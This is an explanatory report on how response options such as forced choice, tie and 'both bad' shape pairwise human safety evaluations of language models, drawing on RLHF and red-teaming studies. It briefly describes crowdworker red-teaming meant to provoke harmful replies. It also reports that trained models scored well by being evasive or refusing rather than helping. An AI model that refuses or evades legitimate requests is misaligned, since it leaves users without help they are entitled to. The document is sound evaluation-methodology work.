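# Response options and judging criteria in pairwise human safety evaluation

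## What does a side-by-side safety comparison measure?

Pairwise human safety evaluation measures how safely AI language models answer people. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, then marks which answer is safer or better. Developers use these comparisons to check a new model against its predecessor, researchers use them to see whether a training method worked, and public websites use them to rank models. The labels depend on the response options as well as the answers. Two annotators who think the same about the answers can record different labels if one can choose only "A" or "B" and the other can also choose "tie" or "both bad".

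### The task from the annotator's seat

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating task as consisting of an output, instructions for rating it and a set of response options. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator compares two outputs, and the options are commonly win, tie or lose.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give whatever help is safe instead of a flat refusal, includes a side-by-side human evaluation. OpenAI took 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, focused on illicit behaviour, and had three to five reviewers judge each comparison. Reviewers saw the prompt and two answers side by side, without model names and in random order, so that a habit of favouring the left-hand answer would not consistently benefit one model. They rated the safety of each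 answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), then picked the more helpful answer or marked a tie, then picked the answer with the better balance of help and safety. They also briefly explained their choices. They had no safety policy to apply, so the ratings reflect their own sense of what is dangerous.

Arena, the public voting site long known as Chatbot Arena, uses a simpler version of the same screen and asks visitors which answer they prefer, not which is safer. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, visitors type their own prompt, read two anonymous answers, vote, and only then learn which models wrote them. A vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it while the names were hidden, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

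Labels from side-by-side comparisons can be used to measure models or to train them towards the answers people chose. The same labels can be used for both, and Arena shares some of its data with model developers. This section is about using them to measure accurately how two models compare or how often one of them gives an unsafe answer.

### Relative choices and absolute verdicts

Relative and absolute safety figures need different judgements. A relative judgement identifies the better of two answers, while an absolute judgement rates a single answer against a standard, for example as safe or unsafe.

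OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement sought help planning violent attacks from two anonymous models at once and rated which responses were safer. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking, won 65.1% of the time against OpenAI's o3 (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). This clear lead shows only relative safety. Both models could have given dangerous help in 1% of conversations, or in 60%, and produced the same win rate.

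The same two models met in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, this time with absolute verdicts. Reviewers rated 90% of gpt-5-thinking's answers safe or borderline safe, against 85% of o3's. The prompts and the people differed, so nobody can convert one result into the other. Still, a lead of nearly two to one and a gap of five percentage points would leave a reader with quite different impressions, and both can be right. A model can win most of its comparisons by being a little more careful in answers that were nearly all acceptable anyway. (Five points is not nothing, either: it means a third fewer unsafe answers.)

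Ties also don't show how safe either answer is. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on teaching models to rework refusals into safe and useful answers, compared each model's answers before and after training. The judge was a language model, not a person, and it rated almost every pair a tie on harmlessness. *SHARD* acknowledges that this shows only that the new answers are no less safe than the old ones. To check whether the new answers were safe, the researchers ran a separate safety classifier on each one alone. It passed between 91.5% and 100% of them, depending on the model.

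One reason to keep the comparison, rather than collect only absolute verdicts, is that people are more consistent when they compare. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both ways, with each expert covering one category of painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely several judges' rankings match. Agreement was 0.795 when the experts chose between paintings and 0.697 when they scored them from 1 to 5. But the choices alone produced a ranking in arbitrary units, and the scores were needed to fix the scale. The size of the gap may not carry over from paintings to safety judgments. Comparisons should still supply the order and scores the scale, because that is what judges are asked for in each case.

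An absolute verdict on an answer can also change when annotators see another answer beside it. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these inconsistencies were probably ties that became one-point leads. The paper's explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities of an answer when they see it next to another.

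### A small model of a vote

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of Chatbot Arena votes, give a simple rule for when a person rejects both answers. Let qA and qB be the quality of each answer as the annotator perceives it. Let r be the acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the annotator calls it acceptable. The annotator presses "both bad" when

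max(qA, qB) < r

which is to say, when even the better answer falls short. Otherwise the annotator prefers the better one. To cover ties the rule needs one more number, the indifference margin d: the largest difference in quality that the annotator still calls a tie. If the question is "which is safer?", q stands for perceived safety. If it is "which is better?", q mixes safety with helpfulness and everything else the annotator cares about.

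Now picture a plane with qA on the horizontal axis and qB on the vertical. The diagonal is where the answers are equally good, and a band of width d on either side of it holds the pairs that the annotator cannot usefully separate. The threshold cuts off a square in the lower left corner, where both answers fail. With four buttons (A, B, both good, both bad) the regions are:

- **A**: qA is at least r, and qA − qB is more than d. The region for B is its mirror image.
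- **Both good**: qA and qB are both at least r, and they differ by d or less.
- **Both bad**: qA and qB are both below r, however much they differ.
- **No exact label**: the answers differ by d or less, but one just passes the threshold and the other just fails. These pairs fill two small triangles where the band crosses r. An annotator has to treat them as a narrow win or stretch one of the other labels.

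A forced choice records only which of two answers the annotator judged safer. A vote for A can mean that A was clearly safer, that the two were nearly tied and the annotator guessed, or that both were dangerous and A was less so. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) used this design when three annotators each picked the better of two model-written safety explanations in 1,200 pairs.

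A single tie button separates near-equal pairs from clear wins, but it puts two excellent answers and two equally harmful ones under the same label. A vote for A can still mean either that A is safe or that A is unsafe but less so than B. If the instructions don't define a tie, some annotators may also use it to reject two bad answers of unequal quality, which makes ties harder to interpret.

A "both bad" button has a different problem. Suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's messages in secret. Answer A names a type of spyware, and answer B also explains how to install it unnoticed. Both are unacceptable by any sensible standard, but A is plainly less harmful. The annotator can press only one button, so they can record either that both answers are bad or that A is less bad, but not both. If they pick A, a win no longer guarantees that an answer was acceptable, even when "both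 bad" was an option.

If answers were spread evenly over the lower-left square, this overlap, the share of "both bad" pairs that differ by more than d, would be (r − d)²/r². With r = 6 and d = 1 on a ten-point scale, that is 25/36, or 69%. Real answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the true share is probably lower, but there is no reason to think it is negligible.

The threshold and the margin are properties of the judge, not the answers. *SHARD* added two more language models as judges, and they largely agreed with the original judge about which answer was more helpful. The remaining disagreement came from how readily each judge called a tie, which in this report's notation is a difference in d.

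People differ in more than d and r. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, had parents choose between answer A, answer B and "roughly equal". Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29.2% of 120 comparisons. In 11.7% of comparisons, one chose a tie and the other a winner, which a difference in d could explain. In 17.5%, they chose opposite winners, which no difference in d or r can produce. The two people must have perceived the answers differently, or one of them made a mistake.

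### An example with numbers

Suppose an annotator with r = 6 and d = 1 compares models A and B on five prompts. Under forced choice, assume that even the smallest perceived difference decides the annotator's choice.

| Prompt | qA | qB | Forced choice | A, tie or B | A, B, both good or both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 7.0 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | A | tie | both good |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | A | tie | no exact label |
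| 4 | 5.5 | 3.0 | A | A | both bad |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | B | tie | both bad |

Model A's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, is 80% under forced choice and 40% with a tie button. Its unsafe rate, the share of its answers that fall below the threshold, is 40%, because its answers to prompts 4 and 5 fall below it. Model B's is 60%.

If every answer becomes three points worse, the differences between answers don't change, so neither do the labels in the forced-choice and tie columns or the two win rates. Yet model A's unsafe rate doubles to 80% and model B's reaches 100%. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out that comparisons contain no information about the average quality of the items, because shifting them all together leaves their order unchanged. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do contain that information. The four-button screen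 captures part of the decline, since "both bad" now fits four prompts instead of two. But this works only if r stays the same, and Chen and colleagues found signs that it did not on Chatbot Arena.

### From votes to scores

A published win rate depends on whether its denominator includes ties. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gpt-5-thinking won 56% of the helpfulness comparisons and o3 won 32%, so the remaining 12% were ties. If ties are excluded, gpt-5-thinking's win rate rises to 64%.

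Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond chance. If p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by luck, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters in safety work because unsafe answers are often rare. Two annotators who each call 90% of answers safe at random will agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Before they compared pairs, the parents in the study by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues marked single answers acceptable or unacceptable. On a sample that a second parent judged again, the two agreed on 78.0% of labels, for a kappa of 0.525. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 54%.

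To rank many systems at once, evaluators usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength. In the basic form, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses to score arguments, the probability that system i beats system j is

P(i beats j) = γi / (γi + γj)

where γ (gamma) is the strength. A win rate of 65.1% corresponds to a strength ratio of about 1.87 to 1. If A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, A should beat C four times in five, even if the two have never met. Multiplying every strength by ten changes none of these odds, so a Bradley–Terry score has no more to do with an absolute standard of safety than the votes behind it. The basic formula also has no outcome for a tie, although extended versions do.

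A single score per model is a simplification, and it is inaccurate where developers most need accuracy, in comparisons between versions of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Arena votes in these comparisons were 1.37 times as lopsided as the formula predicts.

### What each set of buttons records

| Buttons | What a vote can record | What it cannot record | Example |
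|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A winner for every pair | Near-equality; whether either answer is acceptable | *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* |
| A, tie, B | A winner or near-equality | Whether tied answers are both safe or both unsafe; whether the winner is safe | The human check of the judge in *SHARD* |
| A, B, tie, both bad | A winner, a tie or the rejection of both answers | Which of two rejected answers is less bad | Chatbot Arena, as Chen and colleagues describe it |
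| A, B, both good, both bad | A winner, two acceptable equals or the rejection of both answers | Which of two rejected answers is less bad; a near-tie across the threshold | – |
| A, B, undefined "neither" | A winner, or that the annotator named none | Whether the answers were equal, both unsafe or too hard to judge | – |
| A, tie, B, plus a verdict on each answer | A winner or a tie, and whether each answer is acceptable | How large the difference is, unless the verdicts use a finer scale | Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, in two separate phases |

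## What happens when annotators must choose between two unsafe answers?

An annotator who can only choose A or B must pick one even when both answers are unsafe, and that choice looks like any other in the data. The best-known labels of this kind date from 2022, when the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its chatbots and compare the replies.

### How the early datasets treated bad pairs

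In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn, and they picked one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training treated the other reply as the better one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

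Workers also marked how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and counted the rest as equal wins, so the dataset has no ties. A worker who saw little difference could exclude a pair by choosing the weakest setting, so the choice was not quite forced. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to pick a button near the middle if the two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. In effect, the middle buttons were an unlabelled "neither" option. But the filter removes only pairs that are close in quality, so two dangerous replies stay in the data if one is clearly worse.

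Bai and colleagues left the criteria loose because they wanted to test training techniques, not to lay down what "harmless" means. They also hoped that a large and varied dataset built on workers' intuitions would give about as good a return as a smaller one that researchers had checked closely. The labels were noisy. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.26. The same 63% would result if both sides saw the same winner in 26 pairs out of 100 and guessed on the other 74. (The sample came from the helpfulness and red-teaming data combined, and the researchers suspected it was a poor one, because their model also did worse on it than on the full test set.)

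Bai and colleagues came to regret asking workers to pick the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from the worker's pick, so red-teaming conversations grew more harmful as they went on. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but it left few examples of good replies to harmful requests. Models could score well by saying they couldn't answer, and had little chance to learn how to explain why a request was harmful or talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues therefore recommended that others have workers pick the better reply, but in early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harm found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply and often made mistakes.

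*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-teaming work in more detail, covering 38,961 attacks by 324 workers. Showing two replies gave each worker twice as many chances to catch a failure and produced labelled pairs for training a reward model, which learns from comparisons to score any single answer. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, and let the workers decide through their choices. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so the working definition of harm largely reflects their judgments.

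Three reviewers later read 1,000 of these conversations and rated how well the attacker had got the model to say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. This shows how differently people understood "bad", but it doesn't measure how reliable the choices between replies were, because the ratings were absolute and covered whole conversations.

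Some later projects also set such pairs aside. The annotator instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, include an option for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless, but reserve it for egregious cases. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) excluded 16 of 481 safety pairs because of ties or abstentions, and one tie was between two harmful answers. These counts do not reflect natural rates, because the researchers had generated many of the answers under special instructions.

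### Relabelling Anthropic's pairs with four options

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined Anthropic's data in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* to find out why its labels were unreliable. They first took eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark and counted how many agreed with each human label. The data's "harmless" split contains the red-teaming pairs.

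| Split | No model agrees | 1 to 3 agree | 4 to 7 agree | All 8 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8.0% | 30.9% | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| Helpful | 6.8% | 14.2% | 36.6% | 42.4% |

Fewer than half of the eight reward models agreed with the human label on 39% of harmless pairs, compared with 21% of helpful pairs. This disagreement doesn't prove that the humans were wrong, because reward models have biases too. At least four of the eight were trained partly on the same Anthropic data, which should make agreement higher than it would be with independent models.

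The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each of the four agreement groups, half from each split, for a total of 160. Three members of their lab labelled every pair with one of four options: the originally chosen answer is better, the rejected answer is better, both are good, or both are bad. They had no strict definition of helpful or harmless, as in the original project, but they had to explain their labels.

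Yeh and colleagues report the overall results in the current version of their paper, now titled *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. The majority label was "both bad" for 25% of the pairs, and for another 25% the majority preferred the answer that the original worker had rejected. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46.

The "both bad" labels were concentrated in the harmless split. A quarter of the 160 pairs, or 40, had this label. If more than half of those came from the 80 harmless pairs, the rate there was between 25% and 50%. The rate in the full harmless split may be higher, because "both bad" was most common in the two middle agreement groups, which make up half of the sample but 70% of the split. However, each group contributed only 20 harmless pairs. The red-teaming design also steered conversations towards bad replies, so an evaluation on ordinary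 user prompts should produce far fewer such pairs.

Many of the "both bad" pairs were not cases of two dangerous answers. Yeh and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- **Harmful advice in both answers (39%).** Examples include workable ways to kill birds or cheat in exams.
- **Misinformation or irrelevance in both (36%).** An answer might wander off to talk about TV shows, for instance.
- **Differing criteria (25%).** Annotators weighed harmlessness, relevance and other qualities differently. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about using a dog whistle on the neighbourhood's dogs. One answer drifts into the political meaning of "dog whistle", and the other stays on the subject but might help the user bother the dogs.

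The study had only about 40 pairs in total, so 39% is about 15 pairs. Its "both bad" rate does not measure how often both answers were unsafe.

Annotators sometimes disagreed because they had different thresholds for what counts as an acceptable answer. This caused 37% of the cases where they failed to agree, but none of the cases where a majority chose "both bad". For example, when a user asked for help creating a fake online identity, one answer gave steps for changing the name and phone number on a Google account. Some annotators thought this answer was harmless and preferred it, while others called both answers harmful.

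### Were the original choices random?

Yeh and colleagues argue that when both answers give harmful advice, there is no basis for calling one less harmful, so a person without a "both bad" button has to choose at random. The relabelling doesn't test this claim, the strongest in the paper, because annotators who pressed "both bad" didn't have to say which answer was worse. Some of those pairs may have been as unequal as the two spyware answers in the previous section.

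The reward models tended to split on these pairs, which is indirect evidence that neither answer was much safer, since they would presumably have agreed more often if one had been. But Anthropic's filter suggests that workers did see a difference, because it kept only pairs where a worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Some workers may have guessed and chosen a stronger setting anyway, perhaps because nobody had told them what the weakest one was for. Still, a worker who saw no difference could have chosen the weakest setting, so it seems unlikely that all of these choices were random.

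A simple, direct test would be to have several people judge the same "both bad" pairs, this time with instructions to choose the less harmful answer. If their choices agreed no more often than chance, the case for discarding such labels would be much stronger.

### Does removing these pairs produce a better model?

Yeh and colleagues recommend a "both bad" button so developers can remove pairs marked that way before training. In support, they report that a model trained on a cleaned version of Anthropic's data did better than one trained on the original.

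Relabelling the whole dataset by hand was impractical, so the researchers cleaned it using eight reward models. If none of the models' preferences matched the human label, they flipped the label. If only one to three matched, they removed the pair, but only in the harmless split. They left all other pairs unchanged. They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the original data and another on the cleaned data. For this they used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of them. With three other training methods, the figure was 71% to 73%.

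The gain can't be credited to removing "both bad" pairs alone, because the cleaning also flipped labels. Red-teaming comparisons make up about 27% of Anthropic's data, so removing 31% of them cut the data by roughly 8%. The cleaning flipped the labels on another 7%. The researchers attributed 64% of the errors they examined in the flipped group to plain labelling mistakes, which a "both bad" button would do little to prevent.

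The researchers also trained a model on data with only the flips, and the full cleaning had a higher win-or-tie rate, so removal may have helped. But with 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 77% is about 68% to 84%, and a modest gap between two cleaning methods could easily be noise.

Another comparison in the paper, however, suggests that the removed pairs were still useful once relabelled. A ninth reward model scored answers on the full test set. It gave an average of 7.32 to the model trained on data from the full cleaning, and 7.40 to a model whose training data kept all the low-agreement pairs with their labels flipped. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because the ninth reward model may well share the preferences of the eight that decided which labels to flip.

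The removed pairs were also only a proxy for "both bad" pairs. The method removed a whole agreement group, including pairs with a clear winner, and kept the many "both bad" pairs on which four to seven models had agreed with the human label. The 77% win-or-tie figure also counts ties in the model's favor, so it could also come from a model that won 23 of 100 comparisons, lost 23 and tied 54.

In the paper's other main comparison, the model trained on cleaned data correctly predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, and the original model correctly predicted 72% in its own. The test sets differ, and cleaning makes a test easier. If the original model was right on half of the removed pairs and on a fifth of the labels that the cleaning flipped, it would score about 79% on the cleaned test set without retraining. Those two rates are invented, but they show that the easier test alone could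 account for about 7 points of the 11-point gap.

Part of the difficulty is that no preference label can be checked against a ground truth. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes this problem and therefore also judges each method by the models it produces. A fairer test of the "both bad" button would remove only the pairs that people had marked with it, change nothing else, and compare the result with removing the same number of pairs at random.

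### One hundred prompts

The effect on measurement doesn't depend on any of this, as an invented example shows. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 prompts. Both answers are unsafe on 40 prompts and both are safe on 30. Only A's answer is safe on 20, and only B's is safe on 10. A's unsafe rate is therefore 50% and B's is 60%.

Annotators must name the safer answer. When only one answer is safe, they pick it, and on the other 70 prompts they choose at random. A wins the 20 comparisons where only its answer is safe and, on average, 35 of the random choices, for a total of 55.

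Now replace the 40 unsafe pairs with safe ones. A still wins 55%, but the unsafe rates fall to 10% and 20%.

Coin flips favour neither model, but real annotators who see no difference in safety may choose by tone, length or formatting instead. If they prefer B's style in 80% of the 70 undecided pairs, B wins 56 of them. With the 10 it already had, B wins 66% of the safety comparison despite being the less safe model.

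In general, let u be the share of undecided pairs, w the share of decided pairs that A wins, and b the share of undecided pairs that go to A. Then

A's win rate = (1 − u)w + ub

Here u is 0.7 and w is two thirds. A falls below 50% if b is below 0.43, so B needs to win only 41 of the 70 undecided pairs to lead overall. If annotators all share the same taste, adding more of them would make the wrong answer more precise but would not correct it.

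Unbiased guessing can also mislead in a single round of votes, although collecting more votes fixes this. If annotators guess at random on 70 pairs, A fails to beat B about one time in seven, even though A is the safer model and wins the decided pairs two to one.

| What annotators do | A's win rate | A's unsafe rate | B's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin on the 70 undecided pairs | 55% | 50% | 60% |
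| The same, after the 40 unsafe pairs become safe | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| Favour B's style in 80% of the undecided pairs | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Find A less harmful in 30 of the 40 unsafe pairs, B in 10, and flip a coin on the 30 safe pairs | 65% | 50% | 60% |

### The case for "less harmful"

The counterargument to all this is in the last row of the table. Two unsafe answers often differ greatly in severity. An insult is less harmful than working instructions for an attack, and a vague hint is less harmful than a full recipe. If annotators can see such differences, A's 65% reflects that A usually fails less badly when both models fail, which the unsafe rates don't measure. A "both bad" button would hide this by putting all 40 pairs under one label.

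There is evidence that choices between two unsafe answers carry information about harm. Bai and colleagues used a reward model trained only on comparisons to score conversations from another project, in which people had marked each reply as harmful or not. The model gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores. It had also trained on helpfulness pairs, so the red-teaming choices may not fully explain this result, and many of those choices were between a safe reply and an unsafe one. But the result would be hard to explain if most of the labels had been noise.

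Ganguli and colleagues used the labels to make a model safer. For each turn, the system generated 16 replies, scored them with a reward model trained on the workers' choices, and showed only the two least harmful. This made the model particularly hard to attack, according to the attackers' ratings. Those ratings are better evidence than the paper's harmlessness scores, because the scores came from the same reward model that selected the replies. The researchers add that the replies often seemed harmless because they were evasive.

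A choice between two unsafe answers may also be less risky in training than it looks in isolation, because a reward model learns from many pairs. It can learn from one pair that a vague answer is better than a detailed recipe, and from another that a refusal is better than the vague answer, and so rank all three. The risk is greater when the data contain few good answers, as in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, because the model then has few examples of answers that should score highest.

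Whether to force a choice between two unsafe answers depends partly on how annotators make it. If they can rank the harm, the labels help to find the worst failures and train a model to avoid them. If they guess or choose by style, the labels add noise or bias, and allowing ties may be better.

Even a perfect ranking can put a harmful reply first, because the least harmful of 16 replies is still harmful if all 16 are. Ganguli and colleagues found many harmful replies even from their safer models. To find cases where every reply is harmful, annotators have to judge each one separately, which they can do on the same screen as the comparison.

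## Does letting annotators decline to choose improve the data?

An option such as "tie", "no preference" or "don't know" spares annotators from guessing between two answers that look equally safe or equally dangerous. It also lets them avoid judgements they could have made with a little more thought. Researchers in web search, opinion polling, food tasting and consumer choice have studied how people use these options, and their results are mixed.

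### The two cases

The main argument for forced choice is that weak preferences carry information when evaluators pool many of them. Suppose annotators can barely see a difference between two models and pick the safer one 55% of the time. Evaluators can learn almost nothing from one such vote, but in 1,000 votes the safer model would get about 550, and coin flips would produce a lead that large less than once in a thousand tries. If every annotator chose "tie" instead, evaluators would lose this evidence of a difference.

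A "tie" option also lets annotators avoid the effort of a hard comparison. Some annotators need to see a larger difference than others before they name a winner, so the number of ties depends partly on who is judging.

The case for an opt-out starts from the same near-equal pairs. Without an opt-out, an annotator who sees no difference in safety has to choose on some other basis. If that choice is random, more votes will average it out, but if it follows style, more votes won't remove the bias. So the dispute is largely about how people choose when they can barely see a difference in safety.

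### A search experiment with and without a tie button

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared the two designs on search results. They took 12 queries from TREC, a programme for testing search engines in which trained judges grade web pages for relevance. For each query they drew 12 pages, four each graded non-relevant, relevant and highly relevant. They paired every page with every other, for 66 pairs per query and 792 in all.

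Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then chose the more relevant page in each pair. One version of the task offered only A and B, and the other added a button for "equivalent". Each pair got at least three votes from workers who had done well enough on test questions.

| | A or B | A, B or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2,760 | 2,931 |
| Votes per worker | 55.0 | 20.1 |
| Share of votes for "equivalent" | – | 39% |
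| Kappa among workers | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Transitive triples | 96% | 75% |
| Average time to press a button after reading | 1.79 s | 2.07 s |
| Average total time per pair | 34.2 s | 32.4 s |
| Total cost | $62.10 | $76.80 |

A triple is three pages for the same query, and it is transitive if its three majority labels are consistent. If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A should tie with C.

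The tie button halved kappa, made transitivity much worse, and raised the cost by 24%. Only about a quarter of that increase comes from the extra votes. The time differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.10 for pressing the button and p = 0.17 for the total time).

To find out where workers disagreed, Hui and Berberich merged labels in the three-button data. Kappa changed little when they counted every tie as a win for A (0.247) or as a win for B (0.266). But when they merged the wins for A and B, leaving only the distinction between a win and a tie, kappa fell to 0.073, which means workers hardly agreed on which pairs were ties. Hui and Berberich explain that the threshold for naming a winner was vague and varied from worker to worker. They conclude that a tie button significantly lowers the quality of crowdsourced judgements.

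### How much of the damage is real?

Part of the fall in kappa comes from the statistic itself. Two people with nearly the same perceptions can still choose different labels if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and adding a third label creates a second boundary.

We can roughly estimate this effect by assuming that the differences workers perceive follow a bell curve and that any two workers' perceptions correlate at about 0.7. Forced choice then gives a kappa of about 0.50, as in the experiment. If every worker has the same indifference margin, wide enough to produce 39% ties, kappa drops to about 0.38, even though the workers are just as careful. That drop is roughly half of the one Hui and Berberich found.

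The same calculation gives a kappa of only about 0.20 for "tie or not", so the observed 0.073 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. But it gives 0.48 when ties count as wins for A, and the observed kappa was 0.247, so workers with the third button disagreed more than a shared margin can explain.

The two versions also had different workers. The votes per worker imply about 50 workers in the forced-choice version and about 146 in the other. Hui and Berberich don't report assigning workers at random, so some of the gap between the versions may come from differences between the two groups, or from the extra practice the smaller group got.

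The transitivity result is even weaker evidence against ties, because a perfectly consistent judge can fail the test. Suppose a judge calls a tie whenever two pages differ by less than 1 in perceived quality, and three pages have a perceived quality of 6.0, 6.8 and 7.6. The judge ties the first page with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first, which counts as a transitivity failure.

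With the tie button, 668 of 2,640 triples failed, and 530 of those had this form, with two ties and one winner. The other 138, or 5.2% of all triples, are contradictions that no fixed margin can produce. Forced choice had 97 contradictions, or 3.7%. Random voting would give about 27% with the tie button and 25% with forced choice. Counting only contradictions shrinks the gap between the designs from 21 percentage points to 1.5. Ties still make it harder to save money by inferring some labels from others, because two ties don't imply a third.

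### Were the forced votes any good?

The experts' grades provide an independent check on how often workers called a pair a tie. Each query had four pages per grade, so 18 of its 66 pairs (27%), or 216 pairs across the 12 queries, joined two pages with equal grades. Workers called 39% of pairs ties, more than the 27% that the experts' grades would suggest.

Which design agrees better with the experts depends on how the experts' 216 ties are treated. If they are left as ties, the tie button agrees better, with a kappa of 0.419 against 0.358 for forced choice, because a forced choice can never match a tie. Hui and Berberich then assumed that the experts, if forced to choose, would have sided with the workers on half of those pairs. Under that assumption, forced choice agrees better, with a kappa of 0.530 against 0.419 for the tie button.

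The 576 pairs with unequal expert grades need no such assumption. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Majority label on the 576 unequal pairs | A or B | A, B or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The page that experts graded higher | 468 (81%) | 355 (62%) |
| Equivalent | – | 181 (31%) |
| The page that experts graded lower | 108 (19%) | 40 (7%) |

Workers who had to choose picked the experts' preferred page in 113 more pairs than workers who could declare a tie, and picked the wrong page in 68 more. If the two groups would otherwise have voted alike, forced votes on the pairs that would have been ties were right 62% of the time. So weak preferences did carry information, as defenders of forced choice argue.

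But the extra votes also added a lot of noise. A sign test, which measures whether one side wins more often than chance would explain, subtracts the number of wrong labels from the number of right ones and divides the result by the square root of their total. This gives 15.0 for forced choice and 15.8 for the tie button, which are nearly the same. Labels that named a winner were right 90% of the time with the tie button and 81% without it. Forced choice therefore suits a project that needs a label for every pair, and a tie button suits one in which a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

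Hui and Berberich also found about 20 pages on which the crowd seemed to be right and the TREC experts wrong. For the query "view my internet history", the experts had graded one page highly relevant and another relevant. The first was about the history of the internet and the second was a forum question about deleting part of one's browsing history, so neither answered the query. An "equivalent" vote would be more accurate there than the experts' ranking, though it would not show that both pages were useless.

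### How half-votes shrink real differences

A tie button can also distort estimates of how far apart two systems are. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) simulated this in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, which is for researchers who measure things like image quality. Their unit of distance is the gap at which 75% of observers pick the better of two items. Simulated observers pressed "no preference" when the difference fell below a personal threshold, which varied around an average of 0.7 units. Each such vote counted as half a vote for each item. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk then estimated distances with a model that has no outcome for ties, and compared 10,000 runs with the same experiments under forced choice.

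The "no preference" button made the confidence intervals narrower, but the estimated distances were always too small. If two items are one unit apart, 75% of forced-choice votes go to the better one. If observers instead press "no preference" whenever they perceive a difference smaller than 0.7 units, about 58% pick the better item, 13% the worse one and 29% neither. Counting each "no preference" as half a vote for each item gives the better item about 73%, which corresponds to a distance of 0.9 units. More votes would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.

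In the simulation, the bias was large enough to cancel the benefit of the narrower intervals, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice with their software. In a safety evaluation, the same bias would make a new model's decline in safety look smaller than it is. A statistical model that includes ties could remove the bias, but fitting it requires extra data on how often observers press "no preference" when two items are identical.

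The simulation favours forced choice by assuming that observers always respond to the true difference plus random error, however small the difference is. They never fall back on an irrelevant feature when they can't separate the options on the relevant one. If real annotators do this, forced votes have a bias of their own, and the simulation can't show which bias is worse.

### Do people opt out to save effort?

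In opinion surveys, the main worry about opt-outs is *satisficing*, giving an answer that will do instead of working out what one thinks. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that "no opinion" options attracted people with the least education most strongly. According to a later summary in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024), the options reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. For this reason, many survey organisations don't offer "don't know" on opinion questions.

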